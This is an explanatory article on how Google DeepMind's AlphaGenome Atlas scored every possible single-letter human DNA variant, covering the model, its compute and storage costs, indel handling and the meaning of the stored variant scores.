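# AlphaGenome Atlas: how the genome-wide database of predicted DNA variant effects was built and how to use it

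## Why most DNA variants are hard to interpret, and what AlphaGenome predicts

Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, a database of predictions about human DNA, on September 8, 2026. For every possible single-letter change in the human genome, it stores thousands of estimates of what the change would do inside cells, such as whether it would make a gene more or less active and in which tissues. The estimates come from AlphaGenome, a model that DeepMind first opened to researchers in June 2025. Geneticists can use the Atlas to pick out the few variants in a genome that deserve a closer look.

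### Changes inside and outside the protein code

DNA is a chain of chemical letters (A, C, G and T), and the human genome has about 3 billion positions, each holding one letter (Kohli and Avsec, *AlphaGenome Atlas*, 2026). A single-nucleotide variant (SNV) replaces the letter at one position with another. Each letter could be replaced by any of the three others, so there are about 9 billion possible SNVs. Geneticists name SNVs by comparison with the reference genome, a standard human sequence whose most widely used version is hg38 (also called GRCh38). For example, chr22:36201698 A>C means that the reference has an A at position 36,201,698 of chromosome 22 and the variant has a C.

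Only a small fraction of the variants in any one genome materially change observable biology (Switzerland Omics, 2026), and the task is to find them. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), describes testing all 9 billion variants in the laboratory as practically impossible.

Variants are easier to interpret in the roughly 2% of the genome that codes for proteins. Cells read this DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, and each codon stands for one amino acid, the unit from which cells build proteins. A geneticist can look up the altered codon to see whether the protein changes, but not whether the altered protein works worse than the original. Single variants in coding DNA can cause conditions such as sickle cell anemia and Tay-Sachs disease, Scientific American reports.

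The other 98% or so is non-coding DNA, which has no equivalent of the codon table. Some of it controls when and where genes are active. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 98% of observed human genetic variation is in non-coding DNA. A variant there can act through several processes, four of which recur throughout the Atlas.

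Gene expression is how active a gene is, usually measured as the amount of RNA that a cell copies from it. In splicing, the cell cuts stretches called introns out of that RNA and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. Chromatin accessibility is how open a stretch of DNA is. Cells keep most of their DNA tightly packed around proteins, which makes it hard for other molecules to reach. In transcription factor binding, proteins called transcription factors attach to short DNA patterns, called motifs, and turn genes up or down.

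These processes affect one another. For example, in GTEx, a public collection of RNA measurements from human tissues, the variant above, chr22:36201698 A>C, is associated with lower expression of the gene *APOL4* in the colon. Avsec and colleagues found that AlphaGenome predicts the same drop, and they traced it to a likely cause in splicing. The C appears to damage a sequence that marks where the RNA should be cut, so the cell makes a faulty RNA and ends up with less of it.

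A variant can also affect a gene from a distance. In some patients with T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia, a blood cancer, the tumor carries a tiny insertion about 7,500 letters from *TAL1*, a gene that promotes the cancer. The insertion creates a motif for the transcription factor MYB, and *TAL1* becomes more active. Because the insertion doesn't change any protein sequence, the codon table can't reveal its effect, which occurs only in cells where MYB and its partners are active.

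Clinical interpretation still focuses on protein-coding exons and the standard splice sites at their edges, although genome sequencing routinely finds variants elsewhere, according to a September 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics*.

### What goes into AlphaGenome and what comes out

AlphaGenome takes a DNA sequence of up to 1 million letters and predicts what many laboratory experiments would measure along it. The prediction for each experiment is called a track. It is a row of numbers along the DNA for one kind of measurement, or modality, in one tissue, cell type or cell line. The model predicts 5,930 tracks for human DNA and 1,128 for mouse DNA. *AlphaGenome*, a 2025 preprint by Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, lists the number of tracks for each type of output, and the table adds these up by group.

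| What the tracks describe | Experiments or quantities predicted | Human tracks | Mouse tracks | Resolution (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | RNA-seq, CAGE, PRO-cap | 1,225 | 361 | 1 |
| Splicing | Splice sites, how often cells use them, which ones they join | 1,472 | 364 | 1 |
| Chromatin accessibility | DNase-seq, ATAC-seq | 472 | 85 | 1 |
| Histone modifications (chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA) | ChIP-seq | 1,116 | 183 | 128 |
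| Transcription factor binding | ChIP-seq | 1,617 | 127 | 128 |
| Contact maps (which parts of the folded DNA touch) | Hi-C, Micro-C | 28 | 8 | 2,048 |

To predict a variant's effect, a researcher runs the model once on the reference sequence and once on the same sequence with the letter changed, then compares the predicted tracks. A rule called a variant scorer turns each difference into a number. Each run predicts all the tracks at once, and scoring one variant takes less than a second on an Nvidia H100, a data-center chip.

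The long input matters because the DNA that controls a gene may lie far from it. Enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity, are the usual example. In 465 of 471 enhancer–gene pairs confirmed by laboratory experiments, the enhancer lies within 1 million letters of the gene. Earlier models had either a long input or fine resolution, but not both. SpliceAI, a widely used splicing model, predicts letter by letter but takes in no more than about 10,000 letters. Enformer and Borzoi, two general models of gene regulation, take in roughly 200,000 to 500,000 letters, but they predict in blocks of 128 or 32 letters, which blurs features as small as a splice site. AlphaGenome combines a long input with letter-by-letter prediction. However, Avsec and colleagues report that it still underestimates the influence of very distant enhancers, so it does not make full use of its million-letter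 input.

DeepMind trained the model on existing data, mainly from ENCODE, GTEx, 4D Nucleome and FANTOM5, large public projects that had spent years measuring gene regulation in human and mouse cells (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025, *AlphaGenome*). First the team trained a group of "teacher" models to predict the experimental measurements from the reference sequence. Then they trained a single "student" model to reproduce the teachers' predictions on sequences with random mutations added, a technique known as distillation. The student model scores the variants.

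The teacher models learned from measurements along the reference genome, not from a list of variants with known effects, so a good variant prediction means that the model picked up something general about how sequence controls cells. The tracks cover only what the public projects measured. There are 1,617 human tracks for transcription factor binding but only 28 for contact maps, and a cell type that nobody assayed has no track of its own. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) lists this dependence on the cellular contexts in the training data as an important limitation of the model.

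### The benchmark record

DeepMind tested AlphaGenome's variant predictions on 26 benchmarks, comparing it with the strongest outside model for each. AlphaGenome matched or beat that model on 24 benchmarks in the 2025 preprint and on 25 in the version *Nature* published on January 28, 2026. The exception in the published version was a laboratory test of whether rare variants disrupt splicing, where Pangolin, a specialized splicing model, scored 0.54 and AlphaGenome scored 0.51. Both scores are the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher the better a model ranks true cases above the rest.

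Many of AlphaGenome's wins over other models were narrow. On variants from ClinVar, a public archive of clinical judgments about variants, it separated harmful from harmless ones deep inside introns or at "silent" coding positions with an AUPRC of 0.66, against 0.64 for Pangolin. Gains on gene expression were bigger. Avsec and colleagues took variants that population data tie to a change in a gene's expression and measured how many each model could recover while getting the direction of the change right 90% of the time. AlphaGenome recovered 41%, a real advance over Borzoi's 19%, but it still missed more than half of these variants.

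The benchmarks mostly test predictions of molecular effects. A predicted fall in a gene's expression is not enough to predict disease, which also depends on what the gene does, how the body develops and the person's environment. Žiga Avsec, who leads DeepMind's genomics work, told Scientific American that predicting how a disease shows itself from the genome "is an extremely hard problem" and that the model could not do it. The model can, however, narrow down which variants might contribute to a disease.

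### From an interface to a database

At first, researchers used AlphaGenome through an application programming interface (API), writing short programs that sent a sequence or a variant to DeepMind's servers and received predictions back. The service opened on June 25, 2025, free for non-commercial research, and DeepMind later put the model itself on the code-sharing site GitHub for academic use. About 3,000 scientists had used AlphaGenome by January 2026, UNB reported. By September, some 9,000 had used the API, according to SiliconANGLE, which says the coding it requires kept the number low. That may be part of the reason, but the number of users still roughly tripled in those eight months.

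Scale was the harder limit. Google DeepMind's official documentation, *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome*, recommends the API for jobs that need thousands of predictions and describes it as probably unsuitable for more than 1 million. Many questions in genetics require more than that. A study that compares rare variants across tens of thousands of people may involve hundreds of millions of variants. In January 2026, all users together were making about one million API calls a day, according to DeepMind figures reported in Particle.news' *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGenome, an AI That Predicts Gene Regulation*. At that rate, with one variant per call, it would take about 25 years to cover the 9 billion possible SNVs. It made more sense for DeepMind to run the model over the whole genome once and store the predictions.

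Geneticists already worked this way. CADD, which dates from 2014, gives every possible SNV in the genome a single score for how likely it is to be harmful, based on many kinds of evidence, including how little a position has changed over evolution. SpliceAI's developers published a table of predicted splicing effects for variants within genes. AlphaMissense, which Google released in 2023, covers missense variants, which swap one amino acid for another. dbNSFP gathers the scores of many such tools into one file, mainly for variants that alter proteins.

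A family study shows the uses and limits of such a table. In *Functional characterization of a non-coding RUNX1T1 variant in a kindred*, geneticists looked for the cause of esophageal atresia, a birth defect in which the gullet does not form a continuous tube to the stomach. They found no convincing candidate in the coding DNA, so they sequenced more widely and, after a first filter, had 25 variants shared by three affected relatives. Eight of these had CADD scores above 15, roughly the top 3% of all possible SNVs, and one of the eight lay deep inside an intron. CADD had quickly cut the list by two-thirds, but its scores only rank variants and don't show which gene a variant disturbs, in which tissue, or by what process.

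CADD had offered a score for every SNV in the genome for years, but the Atlas provides more detail behind each score. Fortune (2026) reports that Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president for research, told reporters that any researcher could now reach a comprehensive map of human genetic variation "by simply opening a browser," and called it a first. The claim is fair for the molecular predictions, but CADD's website already offered a single measure of harmfulness.

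DeepMind compares the Atlas to the AlphaFold Database, its collection of predicted protein structures. In 2022 the company expanded that database to more than 200 million predictions, when researchers had determined only about 190,000 structures experimentally. Many biologists with no coding experience used it to look up proteins on a web page. The Atlas follows the same plan with far more data. It takes up about one petabyte (a million gigabytes), more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold Database. That is roughly 110 kilobytes for each of its 9 billion variants, enough to store thousands of numbers.

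### What DeepMind released

The September 8, 2026 release has four linked parts. The largest is the set of molecular predictions for each variant. The second, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score, builds on these predictions and ranks each variant's predicted impact with a single number, using both AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense. The third breaks each AVI score down into the features that contribute to it, such as splicing or gene expression. The fourth is a catalogue of more than 2,500 recurring DNA motifs and their locations in the genome.

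Researchers can use the Atlas through a website, the existing AlphaGenome API, or a "skill" for Google Antigravity, Google's platform for AI agents. Non-commercial use was free at launch, and Google DeepMind promised commercial access through Google Cloud "soon." The company warns that it has not validated AlphaGenome for any clinical use. The Atlas stores predictions from the first AlphaGenome. On November 11, two months after the Atlas launched, *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that aims to predict how variants affect particular human cell types.

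## Computing predictions for nine billion variants

To compute the Atlas's predictions, DeepMind changed each letter of the reference genome to each of its three alternatives, one change at a time, and ran AlphaGenome on each altered sequence. Geneticists call this in silico saturation mutagenesis. "In silico" means on a computer, and "saturation" means covering every possible single-letter change.

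Biologists also do saturation mutagenesis on real DNA, but only on short stretches. Switzerland Omics reports that for the Atlas preprint by Jun Cheng and colleagues, researchers mutated 265 letters of the gene *DNM1* and tested 796 variants in cells. The Atlas covers about 11 million times as many variants.

### One letter at a time

The variant from the previous section, chr22:36201698 A>C, can serve as an example of the procedure.

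1. Take a window of the reference genome with position 36,201,698 in the middle. DeepMind's sample code for this variant, which Agentpedia's guide *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) reprints, uses positions 35,677,410 to 36,725,986 of chromosome 22, a stretch of 1,048,576 letters.
2. Run AlphaGenome on the window to get the predicted tracks for the unchanged sequence.
3. Replace the A in the middle with a C, leave all the other letters alone, and run the model again.
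4. Apply the variant scorers to get one number per track, or one per track and gene where the prediction concerns a gene.
5. Store the numbers. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a G and then a T in place of the A, and move on to the next position.

Changing one letter means recomputing the whole window, because the change can alter predictions anywhere in it. *Dark DNA Unveiled*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes three stages in each run. A convolutional network, which picks out local patterns, condenses every 128 letters into a summary. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, then relates the summaries to one another, and another convolutional network turns the result into tracks. A window of 1,048,576 letters gives 8,192 summaries, which form about 67 million pairs for the transformer to relate. If the transformer worked on single letters,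 it would have to relate about 1.1 trillion pairs.

The unchanged (reference) sequence doesn't need a new run for every variant. Scoring each SNV from scratch takes two runs, or 18 billion for the genome. If the three variants at a position share one reference run, the total falls to 12 billion, and if many neighboring positions share a window, it falls close to 9 billion. Zitnik Lab's *Alphagenome Tools*, a set of ready-made functions from a group at Harvard Medical School, includes a live saturation scan that takes about three model runs per letter, so the reference run adds almost nothing. The tool limits each scan to 500 letters, or about 1,500 runs. Covering the genome this way would take 6 million scans.

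Gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to each letter in the window, can approximate variant effects with less computation. Google DeepMind's *FAQs* list functions in AlphaGenome 2 that compute them. A single gradient calculation covers every letter in the window. However, it extrapolates from an infinitesimally small change, and swapping an A for a C is a much larger one, so a letter can have a negligible gradient and still matter a lot. Saturation mutagenesis avoids this problem by making the actual swap.

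Because the database covers every possible SNV, its scores can also show where proteins are predicted to bind. If a transcription factor binds to eight letters of DNA, changes to those letters weaken the predicted binding, while changes to the letters on either side have little effect, so the scores show where the binding site starts and ends. DeepMind built its catalogue of more than 2,500 motifs from patterns like these, according to Agentpedia. Scoring only variants already seen in patients would have left gaps in these patterns. The full set also allows DeepMind to rank each SNV against all the others, as the AVI score does.

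Agentpedia describes the scan as covering every position in hg38, while Switzerland Omics describes it as covering "essentially every" possible SNV. Positions where the reference has an N, the symbol for an unknown letter, must be exceptions because there is no known letter to replace. The Atlas also excludes large rearrangements of DNA.

The Atlas also omits combinations of variants, which affects far more users. It scores each variant alone on the reference sequence, but a person has millions of differences from the reference, often several within the same window. These variants can interact. For example, one might create a splice site that works only if another is present. Scoring all pairs of SNVs that fit in one window would require roughly 14 quadrillion predictions, more than a million times the number of SNVs in the Atlas.

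### Copying 64 models into one

The distilled student model that scores variants learned from 64 teacher models, according to *Dark DNA Unveiled*. DeepMind trained the teachers with 19 measures of error. One was the difference between the predicted and measured distributions of RNA along the DNA, and another was the error in classifying each DNA letter as a splice site or not.

With distillation, DeepMind needs the teachers only during training and afterwards runs only the student. Averaging the teachers' predictions instead would tend to cancel out mistakes that differ from model to model, but each variant would need 64 times as many runs. Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*, the page for the public version of the model, says that the distillation ran on 64 H100 GPUs.

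During distillation, DeepMind added random mutations to the student's input, shifted the window by random amounts, and swapped the sequence for its reverse complement (the same DNA read from the opposite strand). The mutations matter most for the Atlas, because a model trained only on the reference genome gets just one letter at each position. With the mutations, the student also learned from the teachers' predictions for sequences with other letters at those positions.

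Avsec and colleagues found that the student matches or beats the teachers' combined predictions on benchmarks. So there is no sign that distillation reduces accuracy on average, but it could still lose something in three ways.

First, an average score can hide individual losses. A student model may reproduce the common patterns very well but lose a rare one that its teachers had learned, and the score would barely change if the benchmark had few examples of that pattern.

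Second, the student's targets for the randomly mutated sequences are the teachers' predictions, not laboratory measurements. If all the teachers make the same mistake, for instance because the training data lack a cell type, the student learns it too.

Third, the student loses information about uncertainty. With 64 predictions for a variant, a researcher could see whether the models agreed. If 60 predicted a fall in a gene's expression and four predicted no change, that would be more convincing than an even split with the same average. Agreement wouldn't prove the prediction correct, since the models share training data, but disagreement would be a useful warning. The student returns only one prediction, so it can't provide that warning.

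### What the computing cost

Google DeepMind's launch announcement does not include a figure for the computing the Atlas required, but the published speeds allow a rough estimate. An H100 GPU takes at most one second per variant, so 9 billion SNVs would take up to about 285 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one GPU running for a year. This estimate includes rerunning the reference sequence for every variant.

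Speed tests by the website genomicsxai suggest how much lower the actual computing time might be. On an H200, a newer chip than the H100, one run took about 200 milliseconds on a full-length window and 26.8 milliseconds on a window of about 131,000 letters. The table multiplies these times by 9 billion, assuming one run per variant and negligible time for the shared reference runs. The last row applies an 80-fold speed-up to the one-second figure.

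| Assumption | Time per variant | GPU-years for 9 billion SNVs | Days on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on an H100 | 1 second | 285 | 104 |
| One full-length run on an H200 | 200 milliseconds | 57 | 21 |
| One 131,000-letter run on an H200 | 26.8 milliseconds | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| 80 times faster than one second | 12.5 milliseconds | 3.6 | 1.3 |

genomicsxai found that above about 131,000 letters, doubling the length of the window roughly doubles the computing time. A shorter window would have saved DeepMind most of that time, but it would have cut off distant enhancers. Google DeepMind recommends the longest window for the best accuracy with AlphaGenome 2, but the launch announcement doesn't say which length the Atlas used.

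The 80-fold figure comes from press summaries, which credit it to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. They attribute the gain to distillation and to optimized GPU kernels, the small programs that run the calculations on the chip. The figure is hard to use without knowing the baseline, and there are two plausible baselines.

If the speedup is measured against running all 64 teachers, distillation alone accounts for a factor of 64, provided that the student is about the same size as one teacher. Kernel optimization would then need to increase speed by only another 25%. In that case, the Atlas could still have taken about 228 GPU-years, assuming the student took one second per variant before kernel optimization. That is about 83 days on 1,000 GPUs, which Google can afford but is beyond the budget of most university labs.

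If the speed-up is measured against the public model, the total drops to 3.6 GPU-years. But the public model is already a distilled student, so distillation could have contributed to the speed-up only if DeepMind had distilled it again, probably into a smaller model. Each variant would also have to take only 12.5 milliseconds, less than half the time of the 131,000-letter run on the faster H200. Kernel work, shorter windows and processing many variants together might achieve that speed, but it would be a big improvement on the public code.

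The first baseline fits the mention of distillation better, but that does not settle the question. If there was a second distillation, the Atlas and the public model could disagree slightly about the same variant. Researchers who plan to combine stored scores with scores they compute themselves can check for this by running a few dozen variants through the public model and comparing the results with the Atlas. The code released with that model includes a function for in silico mutagenesis, so a lab with a suitable GPU can also repeat the whole scan on a short region.

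The first AlphaGenome also reduced the computation needed by covering all tissues and cell types in a single run. AlphaGenome 2 handles one condition at a time, such as a particular cell type, and Google DeepMind still directs users to the first model for scores across all tissues at once. Computing an equally broad atlas with AlphaGenome 2 could therefore take many more predictions per variant, unless conditions can share part of the calculation.

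### From tracks to a petabyte

DeepMind could not have kept the full tracks. There are 1,697 human tracks for gene expression and chromatin accessibility alone, each with one value per DNA letter. A full-length window would therefore produce about 1.8 billion values per variant, which would fill 7.1 gigabytes at four bytes each, a common size for stored numbers. Storing them for nine billion variants would take about 64 exabytes, or 64,000 times the size of the Atlas.

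The variant scorers solve this by keeping only the differences that matter, as single numbers. Switzerland Omics reports an average of about 27,000 numbers per variant, whose meaning the next section explains. The storage can then be estimated with simple arithmetic:

9 billion variants × 27,000 numbers = 243 trillion numbers

243 trillion numbers × 4 bytes = 972 trillion bytes, or about 0.97 petabytes

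This is very close to the one petabyte that DeepMind gives as the size of the Atlas. About 12,000 of the 27,000 numbers are an additional type called active-allele scores. Without them, the same calculation gives 0.54 petabytes.

The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that DeepMind stores four-byte numbers with little compression. A petabyte could also hold eight-byte numbers compressed to half their size, or the official figure might include indexes and other files. At least one part of the release is more compact. The downloadable breakdown of the AVI scores has 18 components per variant. At four bytes per component, 9 billion variants would need 648 gigabytes, but the file takes up 283.9 gigabytes. DeepMind must have compressed it, rounded its numbers or left some components out.

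Storing the results is worthwhile only because reading them is much easier than computing them. In the Zitnik Lab tools, a live scan covers at most 500 letters, while a lookup in the Atlas can cover 10,000 letters, or 30,000 SNVs, without running the model.

### Adding insertions and deletions

The Atlas also covers more than 100 million indels, which are short insertions or deletions of DNA letters. DeepMind took these from variants that sequencing projects had already found in people, rather than generating them systematically. It used three sources: gnomAD, a public database that pools variants from many sequencing studies; UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on volunteers in Britain; and All of Us, a similar program run by the US National Institutes of Health. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*, names UK Biobank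 and All of Us among the databases, and Agentpedia adds gnomAD.

Scoring every possible indel was not feasible. Deletions of up to ten letters would be barely manageable, since around ten can start at each position, for a total of 30 billion. The number of possible insertions grows much faster with length, because each added letter can be any of four. At a given point, there are 4 possible one-letter insertions, 16 two-letter ones and 1,048,576 ten-letter ones. The ten-letter insertions alone would number about 3 quadrillion across the genome, and scoring them would take more than a million GPU-years even at 12.5 milliseconds each.

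By comparison, 100 million observed indels add only about 1% to the number of variants in the Atlas. Geneticists who study the general population will find many of the indels they need, but missing indels are a more serious problem in rare disease. An indel that causes severe childhood illness tends to be very rare, or new in the patient, so it is less likely than a harmless one to have appeared in a database. Indels found in tumors can be missing too. The insertion near *TAL1* described in the previous section arises in cancer cells, so databases of inherited variation would not necessarily contain it.

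Indels are also harder to score than SNVs. An SNV changes one letter and leaves the others in place, so a scorer can compare the two sets of tracks position by position. An insertion of three letters shifts everything after it by three positions, so a direct comparison would match the wrong letters. A sharp peak in a track could then look like a loss at one position and a gain at another, even if the insertion had no biological effect.

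AlphaGenome's standard scoring therefore lines up the prediction for the altered sequence with the reference coordinates before comparing it with the reference prediction. Google DeepMind says this follows the method of SpliceAI, the splicing model from the previous section. For a deletion, SpliceAI fills the missing positions with zeros. For an insertion, it keeps only the highest of the values for the extra letters.

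Alignment does not remove every artifact. AlphaGenome predicts transcription factor binding and histone modifications in blocks of 128 letters. If an insertion pushes a binding site into the next block, the signal moves with it, and the scorer may register a change where there is none. SNVs don't have this problem because they don't shift the sequence relative to the block boundaries.

Agentpedia reports that DeepMind used a "shift-augmentation strategy" for the indels in the Atlas. In general, shift augmentation means running a model several times on the same sequence, moving the start of the window by a few letters each time, and combining the results. A binding site that straddles a block boundary in one run falls inside a block in another, so differences caused by the boundaries tend to average out, while a real effect of the indel persists. The repeated runs require more computing. If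 each indel took ten runs, for example, the 100 million indels would need a billion runs, about 11% of the number required for the SNVs at one run each.

The same indel can also be recorded in several ways. In the sequence CAAAT, deleting any one of the three A's gives CAAT, so a file could record the deletion at any of three positions. Geneticists therefore left-align indels, recording each one at the leftmost possible position. AlphaGenome's software doesn't do this automatically, but Google DeepMind provides a function for it. A researcher who skips this step may fail to match an indel with its record in another database and wrongly conclude that nobody has seen it before.

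The Atlas includes indels, but Zitnik Lab's lookup tool accepts only SNVs and directs users with an indel to a live run of the model.

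## What is stored for each variant, and for which tissues

Of the roughly 27,000 numbers stored for each variant, about 15,000 compare AlphaGenome's prediction for the altered DNA with its prediction for the reference. The rest, called active-allele scores, measure how strong the predicted signal is. Most of the numbers are specific to one kind of measurement in one tissue or cell type, and many are also specific to one gene.

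### What each kind of measurement means

AlphaGenome has 11 types of output. Eight correspond to laboratory methods, or assays. The other three describe splicing, which biologists work out mainly from RNA-seq data.

- RNA-seq reads the RNA in a sample and counts how much of it comes from each position in the genome. A drop across a gene's exons means that the cell makes less of that RNA or breaks it down sooner.
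- CAGE captures the chemical cap at the front end of RNA molecules, which marks where the cell began copying. A change can mean that a gene has become more or less active, or that copying now starts somewhere else.
- PRO-cap also finds starting points, but in RNA that the cell is still copying. It can pick up short-lived RNAs that decay before other methods count them, including those that cells make at enhancers.
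- Splice-site predictions give the probability that a letter marks the start or end of an intron. A change means that the variant may have created or destroyed a cutting point.
- Splice-site usage is how often cells cut at a site when they could use it. An intact site can lose out to a stronger one nearby.
- Splice junctions show which cutting points the cell joins together, and how often. They reveal, for example, that the cell has started to skip an exon.
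- DNase-seq uses an enzyme that cuts DNA where it is open. A fall in the signal means that the DNA has become harder to reach.
- ATAC-seq measures the same openness with a different enzyme, which inserts short pieces of DNA wherever it can get in.
- Transcription factor ChIP-seq uses an antibody to pull out one protein along with the DNA it is holding. A fall suggests that the protein binds less well.
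- Histone ChIP-seq does the same for a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA. The mark H3K27ac goes with active DNA and H3K27me3 with silenced DNA, so a rise means opposite things for the two.
- Contact maps come from Hi-C and Micro-C, which join pieces of DNA that lie close together in the folded chromosome and count the pairs. A change can mean that an enhancer has gained or lost contact with a gene.

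The Atlas also has scores for polyadenylation, in which a cell cuts the end of a new RNA and adds a tail of A's. Many genes have several sites where this can happen, and the choice of site can affect how long the RNA lasts. Polyadenylation is not one of the 11 outputs, and Avsec and colleagues did not train the model on any polyadenylation data. DeepMind calculates the scores from the RNA-seq predictions, because the RNA-seq signal shows where an RNA ends.

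Published counts of the modalities differ. AlphaGenome has 11 outputs, and polyadenylation adds a twelfth kind of comparison. For the AVI score, DeepMind merges the three splicing outputs into one, which leaves the ten AlphaGenome features that Switzerland Omics lists.

A four-letter deletion in the gene *DLG1* shows why it helps to have several of these measurements. In a GTEx sample from an artery in the leg, the deletion made cells skip an exon. AlphaGenome predicted that cells would use the exon's splice site much less, that the junctions at the exon's two edges would disappear, and that a new junction would bypass the exon. It also predicted a sharp drop in RNA-seq signal over the exon. A score for the whole gene's expression could easily miss the exon skipping, because the signal over the other exons might hardly change.

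### From two predictions to one number

The main choice in designing a scorer is which part of the predicted tracks to compare. For openness and protein binding, DeepMind compares a short window around the variant, since a variant that breaks a binding site has its strongest effect at that site. For RNA and splicing, it compares the tracks within genes, which can lie anywhere in the million-letter input.

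Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* lists the windows and formulas for AlphaGenome 2. Avsec and colleagues describe the same basic designs for the first model, though details may differ. In the table, REF and ALT are the predictions for the reference and altered sequences.

| Prediction | What the scorer compares | Calculation | Shows direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNase-seq, ATAC-seq, CAGE, transcription factor ChIP-seq | 501 letters centered on the variant | log₂ of (total ALT + 1) / (total REF + 1) | Yes |
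| Histone ChIP-seq | 2,001 letters centered on the variant | Same | Yes |
| RNA-seq | All exons of a gene | ln(mean ALT + 0.001) − ln(mean REF + 0.001) | Yes |
| Splice sites | Exons and introns of a gene | Largest change in probability | No |
| Splice-site usage | Exons and introns of a gene | Largest change in the fraction used | No |
| Splice junctions | Known and strongest predicted splice sites | Largest change in the log of the read count | No |
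| Polyadenylation | 400-letter windows where the cell cuts the RNA | Largest log change in the balance between far and near sites | No |
| Contact maps | 1 million letters centered on the variant | Average size of the change in contacts with the variant's block | No |

PRO-cap is absent because AlphaGenome 2 doesn't predict it, but the Atlas does include it.

The window scores are the simplest to read. Suppose the predicted DNase-seq signal over the 501 letters adds up to 255 for the reference and 127 for the variant. Adding 1 to each total gives a score of log₂(128/256), or −1, which means the variant roughly halves the signal. A score of +1 would mean the signal roughly doubles.

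For a gene score, take the familiar variant chr22:36201698 A>C and the gene *APOL4*. Suppose the predicted RNA-seq signal averages 1.000 over the gene's exons with the reference A and 0.218 with the C:

ln(0.218 + 0.001) − ln(1.000 + 0.001) = −1.519 − 0.001 = −1.52

The averages are illustrative, but −1.52 is the score that Avsec and colleagues report for this variant in the sigmoid colon. The scorer uses natural logarithms, so this score means that a chromosome carrying the C is predicted to produce about 22% as much RNA as one carrying the A, a fall of 78%. Someone with one of each would be expected to have about 61% of the usual RNA, if the two copies act independently. The effect estimated from GTEx data, −0.709, is in the same direction, but it is on a different scale, so the two sizes can't be compared directly.

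The 0.001 in the formula keeps nearly silent genes from producing large scores. If the average signal rose fourfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0004, the score would be 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) without the constant, but is only 0.24 with it.

#### What the scores leave out

A short window can miss effects further along the DNA. For the insertion near *TAL1* described in the first section, AlphaGenome predicted that the activating marks H3K27ac and H3K4me1 would be added at the insertion itself. It also predicted fewer silencing marks near the start of *TAL1*, about 7,500 letters away, and more H3K36me3, a mark of active copying, along the gene. The histone window reaches only 1,000 letters to either side of a variant, so a histone score would include the new marks at the insertion but miss the changes at the gene. The RNA-seq score for *TAL1* would show that the gene had become more active,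 but a researcher would have to run the model and look at the full tracks to see the histone changes at the gene.

The splicing scores don't show the direction of a change. A splice-site score of 0.8 means that the predicted probability of a splice site at some letter in the gene changed by 0.8, but the variant could have created a site or destroyed one. The score also doesn't give the letter's position.

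Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* recommends combining the three splicing scorers into one "merged" score. This is the sum of the largest splice-site score, the largest usage score and one-fifth of the largest junction score. If the three largest scores were 0.8, 0.6 and 3.5, the merged score would be 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.1. The junction score is divided by five because, unlike the other two, it can exceed 1. The merged score is good for finding variants that disturb splicing, and the separate scores help to explain how each variant does so.

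#### Active-allele scores

A fold change doesn't show how strong the original signal was. Suppose a variant halves the predicted expression of one gene from 10 to 5 and of another from 0.01 to 0.005. The scores are similar, −0.69 and −0.61, even though the second gene was already almost silent without the variant.

Active-allele scores supply the missing information. For each track, the scorer takes the signal for the reference and for the variant and keeps the higher of the two. In the example, the active-allele scores are 10 and 0.01, so a researcher can discard the second gene. ("Allele" is the geneticists' word for one version of a piece of DNA.)

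The higher of the reference and altered signals shows whether there is activity worth examining, whether the variant causes a gain or a loss. The reference signal alone would work less well because some variants activate silent DNA. If a variant opens a closed stretch, for example, the reference signal is close to zero and the altered one is high.

#### Raw and quantile scores

Raw scores from different scorers are hard to compare. A splice-site score of 0.5 and an RNA-seq score of 0.5 don't represent effects of the same size, or even the same kind of effect. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) points out that DeepMind gives no cutoff above which a raw score counts as a real change. AlphaGenome's developers have said that calibration might differ between variant classes and between modalities.

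The first AlphaGenome therefore also provides quantile scores, which rank a variant's raw score against those of common variants. Common variants are a reasonable comparison because many people carry them, so few can do severe harm. The *APOL4* score of −1.52 has a quantile score of −1.00. The minus sign gives the direction of the effect, and the 1.00 means that the predicted effect is larger than that of almost every common variant. AlphaGenome 2 provides only raw scores, according to Google DeepMind.

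Quantile scores have two weaknesses. If common variants hardly change a track, a tiny effect can rank near the top. The scale also stops at 1.00, so a strong effect and an extreme one can get the same score. It's best to use the quantile score to see whether an effect is unusual and the raw score to see how big it is.

Researchers who search all the tracks for a variant's most extreme result will nearly always find a high score. By definition, 1% of common variants exceed the 99th percentile on any given score, so across 15,000 scores the average common variant does so about 150 times.

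Avsec and colleagues tested how much a strict threshold helps by counting how many variants passed a given quantile threshold in at least one track. They used 338 variants that probably cause single-gene diseases and 1,140 that probably affect complex traits, with nine matched control variants for each. As they raised the threshold, the likely causal variants stood out more clearly from the controls, but fewer of them passed, especially among those for complex traits. A researcher who already knows which tissue matters can do better by deciding in advance which tracks to check.

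### Why there are 27,000 numbers

The 15,000 scores outnumber the model's 5,930 human tracks because the gene-based scorers produce a separate score for every gene in range. If the window contains ten genes, one RNA-seq track gives ten scores.

The track counts in the first section give a rough breakdown of the 15,000. Chromatin accessibility, histone marks, transcription factor binding and contact maps have 3,233 human tracks in total, with one comparison per track. The remaining nearly 11,800 are for gene expression, splicing and polyadenylation, which have only 2,697 tracks.

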